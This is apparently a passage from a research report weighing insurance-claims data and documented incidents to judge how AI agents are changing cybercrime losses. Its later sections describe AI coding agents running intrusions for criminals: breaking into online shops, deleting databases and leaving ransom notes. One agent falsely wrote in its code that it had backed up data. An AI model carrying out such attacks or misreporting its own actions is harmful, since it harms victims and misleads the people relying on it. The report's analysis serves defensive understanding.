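These sources provide limited evidence about AI because of their timing. Verizon's cases end in October 2025, six months before any model completed AISI's simulated corporate network. DSIT's interviews ended in December 2025 and Sophos's in March 2026, and both covered the previous 12 months. Criminals were already using AI by then, mostly for techniques that Verizon considers well known, but hardly any of these attacks can have involved agents as capable as those of late 2026.

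Later editions of Verizon's report may show whether small firms' share of the victims is growing. A rise of only two percentage points, from 96 to 98 per cent, would roughly double a small firm's risk relative to a large one's. But a few new data contributors could shift the share by that much even if the risk had not changed.

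## What insurance claims show about the frequency, cost and concentration of losses

An insurer knows how many policies it has sold, so it can calculate how often policyholders claim as well as how much each claim costs. Verizon can count victims, but it can't calculate what share of organisations were victims because it doesn't know how many its contributors were watching. At the American insurer Coalition, the expected loss from cyber incidents in 2025 was about $930 for a firm with less than $25 million in revenue and about $15,300 for one with more than $100 million.

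These are averages over very uneven losses, and a small share of claims makes up most of the cost. The most expensive British attack of 2025 hit a company that reportedly had no cyber insurance.

### What a claim includes and leaves out

Insurers check a loss before paying for it and keep recording its costs as they arise. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses insurance claims to track costs that investigators of a break-in rarely see, such as lost business and lawsuits. It covers 69,683 American claims, pooled by a group of insurers, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025.

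Only 55 per cent of these claims had a recorded loss. For the rest, the insurer paid nothing and set nothing aside because the cost was below the deductible, the part of a loss that policyholders pay themselves. Verizon excludes those claims and adds the deductible back to the recorded losses on the others. The ordinary attack therefore costs less than Verizon's figures, which cover only incidents expensive enough for an insurer to pay something.

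Claims data also understate very large losses, because a policy stops paying at its limit. Only about 0.7 per cent of claims reached the limit, but those may be the ones with the largest unrecorded losses. Verizon calls its figures a floor for this reason.

An insured firm is probably better defended than an uninsured one of the same size, because applicants usually have to answer questions about their security and some insurers keep checking afterwards. Chubb, for example, scans its customers' systems and warns them about serious flaws, according to its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). In an appendix to the Verizon study, Mark Camillo, who runs the organisation that pooled the claims, writes that complicated questionnaires make it hard for many small firms to get meaningful cover. Those firms may well include poorly defended ones, such as a ten-person firm with an unattended server.

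Some claims involve no intruder, such as those for lawsuits over how a company's website tracks its visitors. Wrongful data collection cases like these made up 16.7 per cent of recent claims in Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026). Resilience, which insures mostly mid-size and large companies, counted 45.9 claims per 100 policies in the first half of 2026, but only 3.4 per cent of them had led to a loss, or about 1.6 losses per 100 policies. Comparing claims frequency between insurers can be very misleading unless they count the same things.

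### What a policyholder can expect to lose

Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policyholders between January and December 2025. They are in the United States, Canada, the UK, Australia and Germany. Claims frequency rose 3 per cent to 1.54 per cent, while the average loss fell 19 per cent to $116,000. Multiplying the two gives the loss that an average policyholder could expect in a year:

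1.54% × $116,000 ≈ $1,790

This is about 17 per cent less than in 2024, because the fall in the average loss outweighed the small rise in frequency. The same sum works for each kind of claim and for firms of different sizes, using the figures in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026):

| | Claims frequency | Average loss | Expected annual loss per policy |
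|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47% | $27,000 | $127 |
| Funds transfer fraud | 0.42% | $141,000 | $592 |
| Ransomware | 0.32% | $262,000 | $838 |
| All claims | 1.54% | $116,000 | $1,786 |
| Firms with revenue under $25 million | 1.21% | $77,000 | $932 |
| Firms with revenue over $100 million | 5.72% | $268,000 | $15,330 |

In funds transfer fraud, criminals trick a company or its bank into sending them money. Coalition's press release gives a slightly higher average for ransomware, $269,000, which would hardly change the result.

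Business email compromise made up 31 per cent of claims, funds transfer fraud 27 per cent and ransomware 21 per cent. But ransomware accounts for almost half of the expected loss, and business email compromise for only 7 per cent. That 7 per cent understates the damage from hijacked mailboxes, because 52 per cent of the transfer frauds also began with one. Including those frauds, at their average loss of $112,000, raises the share to about 21 per cent.

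Coalition thinks average losses fell because businesses have become better at limiting the damage, with help from their insurer. It sells security tools along with its policies, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation. A shift towards cheap email claims would also have lowered the average, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the average fell by between 14 and 28 per cent within each of the three main types of claim.

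A record 86 per cent of Coalition policyholders hit by ransomware refused to pay, although the average initial demand rose 47 per cent to more than $1 million. Verizon puts the refusal rate among ransomware victims in general at 69 per cent. Insured firms can call on professional negotiators and may have better backups, so they are probably better able to refuse.

The few Coalition policyholders who paid a ransom paid $355,000 on average. Averaged over all ransomware claims, including those where no ransom was paid, ransoms came to about $50,000 per claim, or roughly a fifth of the average loss. Murray and colleagues arrived at a similar split for somewhat larger losses, with about four-fifths of the loss going to things other than the ransom.

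Even so, $50,000 per victim is far more than the $720 to $1,750 that an AI-run takeover of a weak network might cost, according to a rough estimate based on AISI's prices. That estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the money, and the $50,000 average mixes small payments with very large ones. But an 86 per cent refusal rate doesn't make ransomware unprofitable when attempts are cheap.

Firms with more than $100 million in revenue claimed nearly five times as often as those with less than $25 million, and lost about three and a half times as much per claim. Their expected loss is therefore about 16 times as high, at $15,330 compared with $932. But $932 is about six times as large a share of revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue as $15,330 is for a firm with $500 million.

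### Why Chubb's figures seem to disagree

Chubb's reports appear to conflict on small-firm claims. In Chubb's global report, the average small-firm claim fell from about $215,000 in 2024 to $142,000 in 2025, while the average for the largest companies nearly doubled. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes a sharp increase in both the frequency and severity of small-firm claims.

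The table shows both sets of figures, the first for the United States and the second for Europe and the UK. Expected loss is calculated in the same way as for Coalition.

| | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 → 2025 | Average claim, 2024 → 2025 | Expected annual loss per policy, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, small | 1.21 → 1.39 | $215,000 → $142,000 | $2,610 → $1,970 |
| US, large | 15.16 → 9.95 | $2.2 million → $4.4 million | $336,000 → $441,000 |
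| Europe and UK, small | 0.85 → 1.58 | $51,000 → $83,000 | $430 → $1,310 |
| Europe and UK, large | 2.31 → 1.75 | $1.1 million → $2.2 million | $25,900 → $38,800 |

The expected loss of a small policyholder fell by about a quarter in the United States and tripled in Europe.

The tables also use different revenue limits for "small" firms. The limit is $99 million in the US table but $10 million in the European table in the global report. The EMEA report gives the same European results but labels them as covering firms with revenue of up to $99 million, so one of the labels must be wrong. The EMEA report's revenue bands match the US ones exactly and may have been copied from them, but Chubb doesn't explain the difference.

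Chubb sees the European rise as a sign that criminals are increasingly targeting small firms, which is what one would expect if attacks were getting cheaper. However, 2024 was an unusually quiet year, and the 86 per cent rise only returned frequency to its 2020 level of 1.58 claims per 100 policies. Chubb also doesn't publish the number of policies behind the rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the change could be due to chance.

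Large American companies claim on cyber insurance about seven times as often as small ones, while in Europe the two groups claim at almost the same rate. Chubb attributes the difference mainly to lawsuits, which are much rarer in Europe. If that is right, the gap between large and small companies in American claims is wider than the gap in how often they are hacked. Europe would also be an exception to the pattern in breach records, where a small firm is much less likely to be breached than a large one.

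Figures for Australia and New Zealand make this explanation less convincing. Chubb describes the legal environment there as relatively benign too, but its large customers claimed about 49 times as often as its small ones. Differences in deductibles, or a small number of large customers, might matter as much as the legal environment.

### Why a few claims make up most of the cost

Half of the paid claims in Verizon's study cost less than $83,000. One in ten cost more than $920,000, and one in 40 more than $5 million. Verizon says the average is in the seven-figure range, but it withholds the exact number so that AI systems do not pick it up and spread it on social media.

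Because the average claim is at least $1 million, the most expensive tenth of claims must account for at least 59 per cent of the total cost. No claim in the cheaper half exceeds $83,000, so that half makes up at most about 4 per cent of the total. The next 40 per cent of claims cost no more than $920,000 each, so they add at most about 37 per cent, which brings the cheapest 90 per cent of claims to no more than 41 per cent.

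Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are rare but still frequent enough to matter. Between Verizon's $920,000 and $5 million marks, the number of claims falls to a quarter while the size of the loss rises 5.4-fold. If that pattern continued, each higher tier would have a quarter as many claims, each 5.4 times as large, so it would add about a third more to the total than the tier below it. Two points are not enough to establish such a pattern, and it must end somewhere because no company can lose an unlimited amount. But it shows why the total can depend mostly on whichever few very large losses happen to be in the data.

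Claim sizes are heavy-tailed, unlike people's heights. One $100 million claim would add $100,000 to the average of 1,000 claims, whereas adding the tallest person in the world to a group of 1,000 people hardly changes their average height.

Small firms file few of the most expensive claims. Verizon found the following, with small firms defined as those with revenue below $25 million and large ones as those above $250 million:

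| | Small | Mid-size | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a claim | $38,000 | $96,000 | $283,000 |
| Cost exceeded by one claim in 40 | about $1 million | – | over $22 million |

Median claims differ about sevenfold between small and large firms, but extreme claims differ 22-fold, so comparing only typical claims misses much of the difference.

Trends are also hard to read because a few very large losses can distort them. At Resilience, incidents at suppliers caused 81.5 per cent of losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3 per cent two years later. Resilience attributes the fall to the absence of a widespread event, not to its customers becoming less exposed to their suppliers. Chubb's average claim from large American companies nearly doubled, but a handful of cases could explain the increase. Claims from these companies also became about a third less frequent, and if the drop was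 mostly in small claims, the average would have risen even if attacks had not become worse.

### What the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems after an attack at the end of August 2025. It made no cars in September and returned to normal production only in mid-November. Chubb puts the company's loss, as distinct from the cost of the attack, at £485 million.

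The £485 million is JLR's entire loss before tax and exceptional items for July to September. JLR (2025) also blamed American tariffs, lower sales of Jaguar models it was phasing out, and higher marketing costs. But the figure excludes £196 million of direct costs from the attack, which JLR recorded as an exceptional item.

According to Dyson (2025), a journalist at S&P Global, JLR attributed £237 million of lost profit in the quarter to sales missed because of the attack. Adding the £196 million of direct costs brings the total to £433 million. For the following quarter, JLR (2026) reported another £64 million of direct costs and further lost sales whose value it did not report separately.

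The stoppage prevented JLR from making about 50,000 cars, but only 20,000 of those were missing from its sales by the end of September. If JLR lost as much profit on each of the other 30,000, they would add very roughly £355 million and bring the total to around £850 million. The true figure may be lower, since some customers presumably waited for their cars.

JLR's annual results are less useful for this purpose. Profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million in the year to March 2026, but JLR attributes the fall partly to tariffs and a difficult Chinese market.

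The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, put the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) attack to the whole economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* adds that JLR itself would bear over half of the cost, which is not far from the £850 million calculated from its accounts.

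Much of the rest fell on companies that had not been attacked. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* describes how the shutdown threatened to bankrupt businesses in JLR's supply chain. JLR set up a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers early. Some of the harm from attacks on large companies therefore falls on small ones. A small parts maker with excellent security, for example, could have lost weeks of orders.

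Little of this is likely to appear in insurers' records. TechInformed cites reports from people in the insurance market that JLR had not finished buying a cyber policy before the attack. JLR declined to comment. Even an insured company may recover only part of a very large loss. The retailer Marks & Spencer estimated that the 2025 attack on its business caused about £426 million in lost profit and direct costs over six months. It recovered £100 million from insurers, so a database of payouts would include less than a quarter of the loss.

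### Whether many small losses add up to more

The attack on JLR cost the British economy about 14 times as much as all the claims Coalition's policyholders make in a year, which number around 1,540 and total $179 million.

But Coalition insures only a small fraction of businesses. The British government's survey, described earlier, represents about 1.4 million firms. If each had the expected loss of a small Coalition customer, together they would lose $1.3 billion a year. At the rate Chubb reports for small firms in Europe and the UK, they would lose $1.8 billion. Both figures are probably too high, since most British businesses have fewer than ten employees and are likely to be smaller than the average policyholder.

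On these numbers, small firms together lose less in a year than the JLR attack cost, but attacks like that do not happen every year. The Cyber Monitoring Centre thinks it was by far the most damaging cyberattack in British history. One such attack every ten years would cost an average of $250 million a year, well below the estimated losses of small firms, while one every two years would cost $1.25 billion a year, roughly level with the lower estimate.

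This comparison counts only one large victim, JLR. Marks & Spencer and the Co-operative Group were also attacked in 2025, and the Co-operative Group expected to lose £120 million in profit. Adding both companies' losses to the JLR estimate gives about £2.4 billion, or $3.2 billion. These three attacks probably cost Britain more that year than all its small firms lost, though in a year with fewer large attacks the small firms would probably have lost more.

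Even bigger events are possible. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the attack in the third of its five severity categories, and Dyson reports that the 2017 NotPetya attack alone cost insurers more than $3 billion. Nothing since has cost them as much, so most insurers' recent records contain no loss of the kind that could settle the question.

If AI doubled the number of successful attacks on small British firms, it would add up to $1.3 billion or $1.8 billion a year in losses. One extra attack every two years as costly as the one on JLR would add almost $1.3 billion a year. Anyone who expects AI to add more losses through attacks on small firms has to assume that it will not also make attacks as costly as JLR's noticeably more common.

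Some of the losses at large companies also begin with weak defences, as at Equifax. In February 2025, attackers used stolen credentials to get into old servers at Oracle Health, a supplier of medical records systems, and took records from about 80 hospitals. Chubb says the company had not used parts of this system since 2017. An insurer would record this as a loss at a very large company, although the servers seem to have been poorly defended. Resilience similarly traces this year's losses from technical flaws to ordinary patching errors, at companies with average revenue of about $2 billion.

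### Modest losses and people without a policy

A loss that is small for an insurer can be serious for the insured firm. Verizon found losses of up to 3 per cent of annual revenue in the most expensive tenth of claims from small firms, and losses exceeding 7 per cent in the most expensive fortieth. For mid-size and large companies, the figure for the most expensive fortieth was below 2 per cent.

A firm that keeps 5 per cent of its revenue as profit would need almost a year and a half to earn back a loss of 7 per cent of annual revenue. It would also need enough cash to pay its staff in the meantime. Insurance removes much of this risk, and Coalition reports that 64 per cent of its closed claims cost the policyholder nothing. An uninsured firm must cover the whole loss itself. If it closes, its employees lose their jobs, and insurance claims don't include those job losses.

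Small firms can suffer such losses through no fault of their own. Chubb describes a retailer that lost $1.2 million when ransomware took its software supplier offline. For a time the retailer could not order stock, book appointments or sell some of its products.

Other losses fall on people who have no connection to the policy. In another of Chubb's cases, intruders tried to lock the data of a small or medium-sized firm. Security software largely stopped them, but they had already copied the health information and Social Security numbers of more than 4 million people. The insurer paid $4.7 million, a little over $1 per person, mostly to notify these people and monitor their credit. That figure doesn't measure what identity theft would cost any of them, and it includes nothing for the lost privacy of their medical records.

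Ransomware makes up 64 per cent of the claims from public bodies in Verizon's study and 79 per cent of their cost. Yet business interruption accounts for only 16 per cent of their known losses, compared with 31 per cent for manufacturers, probably because such cover mainly replaces lost income. A factory that stops for a week loses sales, but a council that cannot process housing benefit for a week may lose hardly any income, even as its residents fall behind on their rent.

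Insurance claims also omit some of the harm that attacks on clinics and schools do to patients and students. A hospital's claim will not include the harm to a patient whose treatment is delayed unless the hospital pays compensation. This year an attack took the learning platform Canvas offline during what Resilience calls a high-stakes academic period, and some students could not get their course material in time. Insurers paid nothing for the interruption itself because it ended within the waiting period that policies commonly set.

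These harms are difficult to price, and including them would not always add more to the losses from attacks on small organisations than to those from attacks on large ones. An attack on a small clinic harms its patients, but the breach at Oracle Health affected patients of about 80 hospitals. Because insured losses omit these harms, they are a poor guide to which organisations most need protecting. A clinic with a modest expected claim may matter far more to the people around it than a retailer of the same size.

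### Looking for an effect of AI

Coalition's and Chubb's figures end in December 2025, months before any model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, while Resilience's run to June 2026. Resilience found no losses from attacks specific to AI, such as the misuse of AI agents. No claim from the first half of 2026 pointed to a fully automated attack or to the use of a flaw discovered by a frontier model.

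This is some evidence that AI agents had not yet caused many expensive break-ins at large companies. It is much weaker evidence about small firms, since Resilience insures few of them. The evidence also covers less than three months after the first model finished AISI's test, and victims may take a while to discover an attack and file a claim.

Insurers also tend to record what went wrong at the victim organisation, which may not reveal the attacker's tools. In one of Resilience's cases, AI-generated voices of a chief executive and a lawyer persuaded a finance chief at a small financial firm to send money to criminals. Despite the use of AI, the attack would count as social engineering, meaning the deception of a person. Resilience recovered all the money, so the attack produced no loss.

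Resilience argues that AI's clearest effect has been to make this kind of deception more convincing. It points out that social engineering caused 17.7 per cent of losses in the first half of 2024 and 85.3 per cent in the first half of 2026. A share can rise because other losses fall, however, and the losses from suppliers had almost disappeared. Multiplying Resilience's claims frequency, the share of claims with a loss and the average loss gives the amounts behind the percentages:

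| | Social engineering's share of losses | All losses per 100 policies | Social engineering losses per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 17.7% | $2.64 million | $0.47 million |
| Second half of 2024 | 41.3% | $2.52 million | $1.04 million |
| First half of 2025 | 46.9% | $1.93 million | $0.90 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 75.2% | $1.22 million | $0.92 million |
| First half of 2026 | 85.3% | $0.73 million | $0.63 million |

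The share grew almost fivefold over two years, but the amount per policy grew by only about a third. The amount per policy was lower in the latest period than in any of the previous three, though it will rise as open claims develop. Even so, these figures do not show that AI has made deception steadily more expensive for Resilience's customers.

Insurance prices do not point to an AI effect either. *Cyber insurance premiums dropped unexpectedly in 2025*, an article on Risk.net, reports that premiums at the broker Lockton fell 11 per cent that year and that Lockton expected them to keep falling into 2026. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so the fall suggests that they did not expect AI to raise their costs much in the near future. But the article attributes the fall to competition between insurers, and says that attacks had become more frequent and more severe. Insurers can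 also raise prices at the next renewal, so they have little reason to charge now for a risk that may appear in two years.

If AI mainly increases the number of attacks on weak targets, the first sign in the claims data should be more frequent claims from small firms. The average loss might stay the same, or fall if the new victims are smaller than the earlier ones. Among the 2025 figures, only Chubb's for Europe show a large rise of this kind, and it came too early for the AI agents of 2026 to have caused it.

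Insurers should be able to detect such a change fairly soon. Coalition receives about 1,540 claims a year, and if claims are independent, that total could easily differ by up to 7 per cent from one year to the next by chance. The 3 per cent rise in 2025 may therefore be due to chance, but a 20 per cent rise would be hard to explain that way. Changes in the total cost will take much longer to interpret, because one very large claim can cost more than hundreds of small ones.

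## Documented attacks carried out with AI

Most of the insurance claims date from before criminals had AI agents that could run an intrusion from start to finish. By autumn 2026 some criminals had such agents, and a few left enough evidence for outsiders to work out what happened. In the most fully documented case, an operator used agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies in about three weeks for roughly $5,000.

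### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the campaign by searching the internet for AI control panels that their owners had left open. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 panels that criminals were probably using. The busiest operator, who may have been one person or a group, ran 14 of them. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) identified many of the victims from the same data.

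The agents started on 25 September with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, they had tried more than 1,200 sites. Fagerland put the cost of the AI usage at about $5,000, which gives these approximate rates:

success rate = 100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8%

cost per attempt = $5,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ $4

cost per break-in = $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50

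Fagerland's count is slightly lower, at over 1,100 attacks, which would make the success rate about 9 per cent. Either rate may be a little low, because successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours and some of the agents were presumably still running when Reuters counted.

The $4 per attempt covers only the AI models, a mixture of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. It excludes the servers, the time spent compiling a list of targets, and anything the operator must spend later to make money from the access. An attempt on AISI's simulated network with a closed model cost far more, about $85, but AISI's agents had to take over a whole network, while these agents only had to get into one website.

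The operator did very little of the work. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and Fagerland thinks that software fed most of the targets to the agents automatically. At 23 hours each, the hundred successful attacks took 2,300 hours, not counting the 1,100 failures. That is more than a full-time employee works in a year. A skilled person might have needed less time per site but could not have worked on dozens of sites at once.

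Some of the victims were very large companies, including SharkNinja, Cummins and the farm equipment maker Deere, which said it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins.

The operator seems to have targeted mid-sized online shops, rather than the smallest shops or the biggest retailers. In a typical task that Fagerland translates, the targets are working online shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, presumably visits per month. Even at $4 per attempt, the operator was still choosing targets by how much money might pass through them.

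It is harder to tell how well defended the sites were. More than nine in ten attempts had not succeeded by mid-October, so most of the sites had at least kept the agents out for a while. At least one successful attack took some skill. The agents found no way into a big company's main application, so they looked for the company's other systems and got into one after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff". A system that holds out for hours and then falls to a subtle weakness is better defended than a server with a default password, so the victims probably include a few reasonably well-run sites.

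Nobody has established what the victims lost, and Reuters could not determine how much data, if any, the operator took, so these are incidents but not confirmed breaches. Fagerland thinks the operator aimed to keep access to the shops' payment systems and profit from it later. The $50 is therefore the cost of gaining access, regardless of whether the operator later stole customers' card details.

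In September, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that criminals using AI agents had broken into 25 companies and stolen at least 600,000 credit card records, an average of at least 24,000 per company. At that rate, breaking into 100 companies would yield 2.4 million records, but this estimate is rough because one or two large thefts could account for most of the 600,000.

### Extortion, stolen accounts and a low-skilled intruder

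In August, Gambit found that a new ransomware gang called Aur0ra had broken into seven organisations with the help of Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX. The gang had accidentally exposed a server to the internet, according to an earlier story in Claims Journal (2026), and Gambit could read 28 of its chat sessions with Cursor's agent. In those sessions, the agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations. The gang's members were apparently more involved than the operator of the online shop campaign, since they chatted with the agent as it worked.

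Another intruder, who had little skill, used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to break into 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server the attacker had used. Many of the attacker's instructions were vague, and Claude worked out the missing steps. Sperisen and colleagues had predicted that novices with agents could break into unpatched systems, but no novices took part in their test. This case is closer to direct evidence for that prediction, although it concerns only one attacker.

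For skilled attackers, the main gain from AI may be speed. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes a case from the security company Sygnia in which a lone attacker used well-known methods and finished in 72 hours what would normally have taken weeks. If "weeks" means three weeks, the attacker could carry out seven such attacks in the time one used to take. That would be volume uplift, provided the attacker could find seven worthwhile targets and handle the proceeds.

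Losses are easiest to see when criminals take money directly. In October an agent spent at least two days attacking OpenCode, an AI coding platform, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of OpenCode's users and spent the users' money, in some cases as much as $1,700. A count of hacked companies would include only OpenCode, though most of those who lost money were its customers.

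### JadePuffer's failed extortion

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported on an attacker it named JadePuffer. Sysdig considers the attack the first documented case of ransomware in which an AI model ran the whole operation. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent got into one internet-facing server and then attacked another, which held a production database. There it locked 1,342 configuration records, deleted entire databases and left a ransom note.

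The agent issued more than 600 separate sets of commands, and after one failed login it found the cause and sent a working fix within 31 seconds. None of its methods was new. Clark describes the systems it attacked as neglected, and some of their weaknesses had been public for years, which makes the attack one of the clearest documented cases of an agent attacking a poorly defended target.

The extortion part of the attack went badly wrong, though. The agent generated a key to lock the data but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so according to Clark the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address in the note appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark cannot tell whether the attacker controls that wallet or the model reproduced the address from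 its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

The agent wrote in its code that it had backed up the data elsewhere before deleting it. Clark found no evidence of a backup. If there was none, the attacker had no copy of the data to return or publish.

These mistakes reduced the attacker's likely earnings but made things worse for the victim. Experienced ransomware gangs generally want to be able to unlock the data, because future victims will not pay if earlier ones paid and did not get their data back. Someone who leaves everything to an agent may not notice that decryption does not work. If many newcomers do this, the damage from ransomware could grow much faster than criminals' income from it, as it did in the extreme case of WannaCry.

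Clark makes a fairly strong case that the agent did everything by itself, but this is not certain. The code contained detailed comments on the agent's reasoning, and the corrections came too fast for a person to have written them. But the agent logged in to the second server with an administrator's password, and Clark does not know where it came from. A person may have supplied it. Clark also could not see what instructions the agent had received.

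Axios includes negotiating with the victim among the steps JadePuffer automated, but Clark's report describes only a note with a payment address and an email contact. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI can take over collecting ransoms, which seems to be what limits ransomware gangs' income.

### An espionage campaign against governments

Attackers have also used AI against victims that one would expect to be better protected. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code to compromise government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic's Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the model itself carried out many stages of the intrusions and made decisions along the way, including what data to collect.

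Guru and colleagues gave these attackers the highest possible risk score, 100, although dozens of medium-risk attackers had used a comparable range of techniques. These attackers scored higher because they had built software around the model that let it link one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for a person. In 2025, an AI-run campaign against governments therefore still seems to have needed people who could build such software. That may be less of an obstacle now, because Cairn, the software used in the online shop campaign, is open source. Its author says it was not designed for hacking.

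A government body may lack strong defences, as Equifax did. Guru and colleagues do not describe the defences of the organisations the attackers breached. The campaign shows that AI could help attackers against valuable targets, but some of those targets may also have had neglected systems.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues looked for a trend in attackers' use of AI by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the attacker seemed, how much the model had contributed to the harm the attacker asked for, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring at least medium rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

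Guru and colleagues add the score's three components instead of multiplying them, so an account can score points even when one component is missing. Somebody who used Claude to write working malware would score points even if there was no known victim. This makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but a higher score does not mean that more attacks succeeded or that losses were greater.

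Guru and colleagues chose only banned accounts that had enough detail about what the attackers had done, so the sample is also not random. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The ratio of riskier accounts to others rose from about 0.5 in the first half of the year to about 1.3 in the second. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to catch and document a riskier account, relative to the rest. That would be a large improvement in six months, so I doubt that better detection explains the whole rise, but it could easily explain part of it.

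Most of these attackers did not use Claude in the way that AISI's cyber ranges test. About two-thirds used it to write malicious software. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. In the second half of the year, attackers shifted somewhat away from phishing and towards work inside networks they had already entered. The data ends in March 2026, a month before the first model completed AISI's simulated corporate network.

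Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between attackers' technical sophistication and the rest of their risk score, so differences in sophistication account for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. Technically weak attackers often asked for help with fairly dangerous things. These findings support the idea that AI helps people who lack skill. But the researchers sorted the accounts by what the attackers asked for, not by the size or defences of their victims, so their analysis does not show whether poorly defended organisations suffered most.

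Verizon's 2026 report includes some of the same results, so it is not an independent check on them. Verizon concluded that criminals were mostly using AI for well-known techniques. If so, AI mainly helped with attacks that a well-maintained system has a reasonable chance of withstanding, so poorly defended systems are more likely victims.

### What it means to link an attack to AI

In October, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a much more dramatic figure, from a survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that control who can log in to what. Pogorelec's (2026) *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* reports that all 1,200 IT and security professionals surveyed worked at organisations that had already suffered a successful ransomware attack.

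The CBS News headline is slightly misleading, because the article's first sentence describes 84 per cent of surveyed victims, not of attacks. The two shares can differ considerably, since 69 per cent of the organisations in this survey had suffered several successful attacks within a year, and a victim of five attacks might have had only one in mind when answering.

"Linked" also covers both attacks carried out with AI and attacks that exploit the victim's AI. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* uses the 84 per cent figure for attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40 per cent of respondents were victims of an AI-based attack, and that 44 per cent said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These shares add up to 84, so the headline figure may be their sum. If so, more than half of it comes from attacks in which the victim was using AI but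 the criminals may not have been.

Victims often cannot reliably tell what tools the criminals used, since a fluent, well-researched email may come from a language model or from somebody who writes well. Resilience found no sign of a fully automated attack in its claims from the first half of 2026. The gap between none and 84 per cent comes mostly from how an AI attack is defined, since a broad enough definition would include every email that a criminal ran through a chatbot.

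Semperis' respondents also seem to differ from other ransomware victims. Their organisations paid a ransom in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for victims in Verizon's data and 14 per cent for Coalition's policyholders. Swatting, a false emergency call made to send police to someone's location, was reported by 23 per cent. The survey may have reached victims of unusually aggressive gangs, or respondents may have interpreted the questions broadly. Either way, it would be unwise to apply the 84 per cent to ransomware in general.

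Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), a survey by another security company, reports that 65 per cent of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. This finding has a similar problem, because to confirm it a victim would have to know how the same attack would have gone without AI.

Security companies see more of attackers' behaviour than victims do, so their figures are better evidence that attackers are adopting AI. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, one of the largest of these companies, found that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. However, adoption does not prove uplift, because a gang that uses AI for its usual attacks raises the count of AI-enabled attacks without raising the total number of attacks.

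The two can be far apart. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year before any of them uses AI.

| | No gang uses AI | Half use it and gain nothing | Half use it and double their attempts | All use it and make 5% more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total attempts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 5,250 |
| Attempts made with AI | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,250 |
| Share made with AI | 0% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
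| Attempts added by AI | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 250 |

If every gang used AI, all attacks would be linked to it, but AI could have added only a tenth as many attempts as in a case where two-thirds of attacks were linked to it. Even an accurate figure of 84 per cent for the share of attacks linked to AI would therefore be very weak evidence of how much extra crime AI causes.

### Which attackers get caught

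An AI company can see misuse only on its own service, so Anthropic can ban an account that uses Claude to attack a shop but cannot see somebody running an open model on a rented server. The operator of the online shop campaign used both DeepSeek and Claude, so Anthropic could have seen only part of the activity. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios in the summer that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models needed more expertise and computing power. If hackers switch to open models, attacks could increase even as Anthropic bans fewer accounts.

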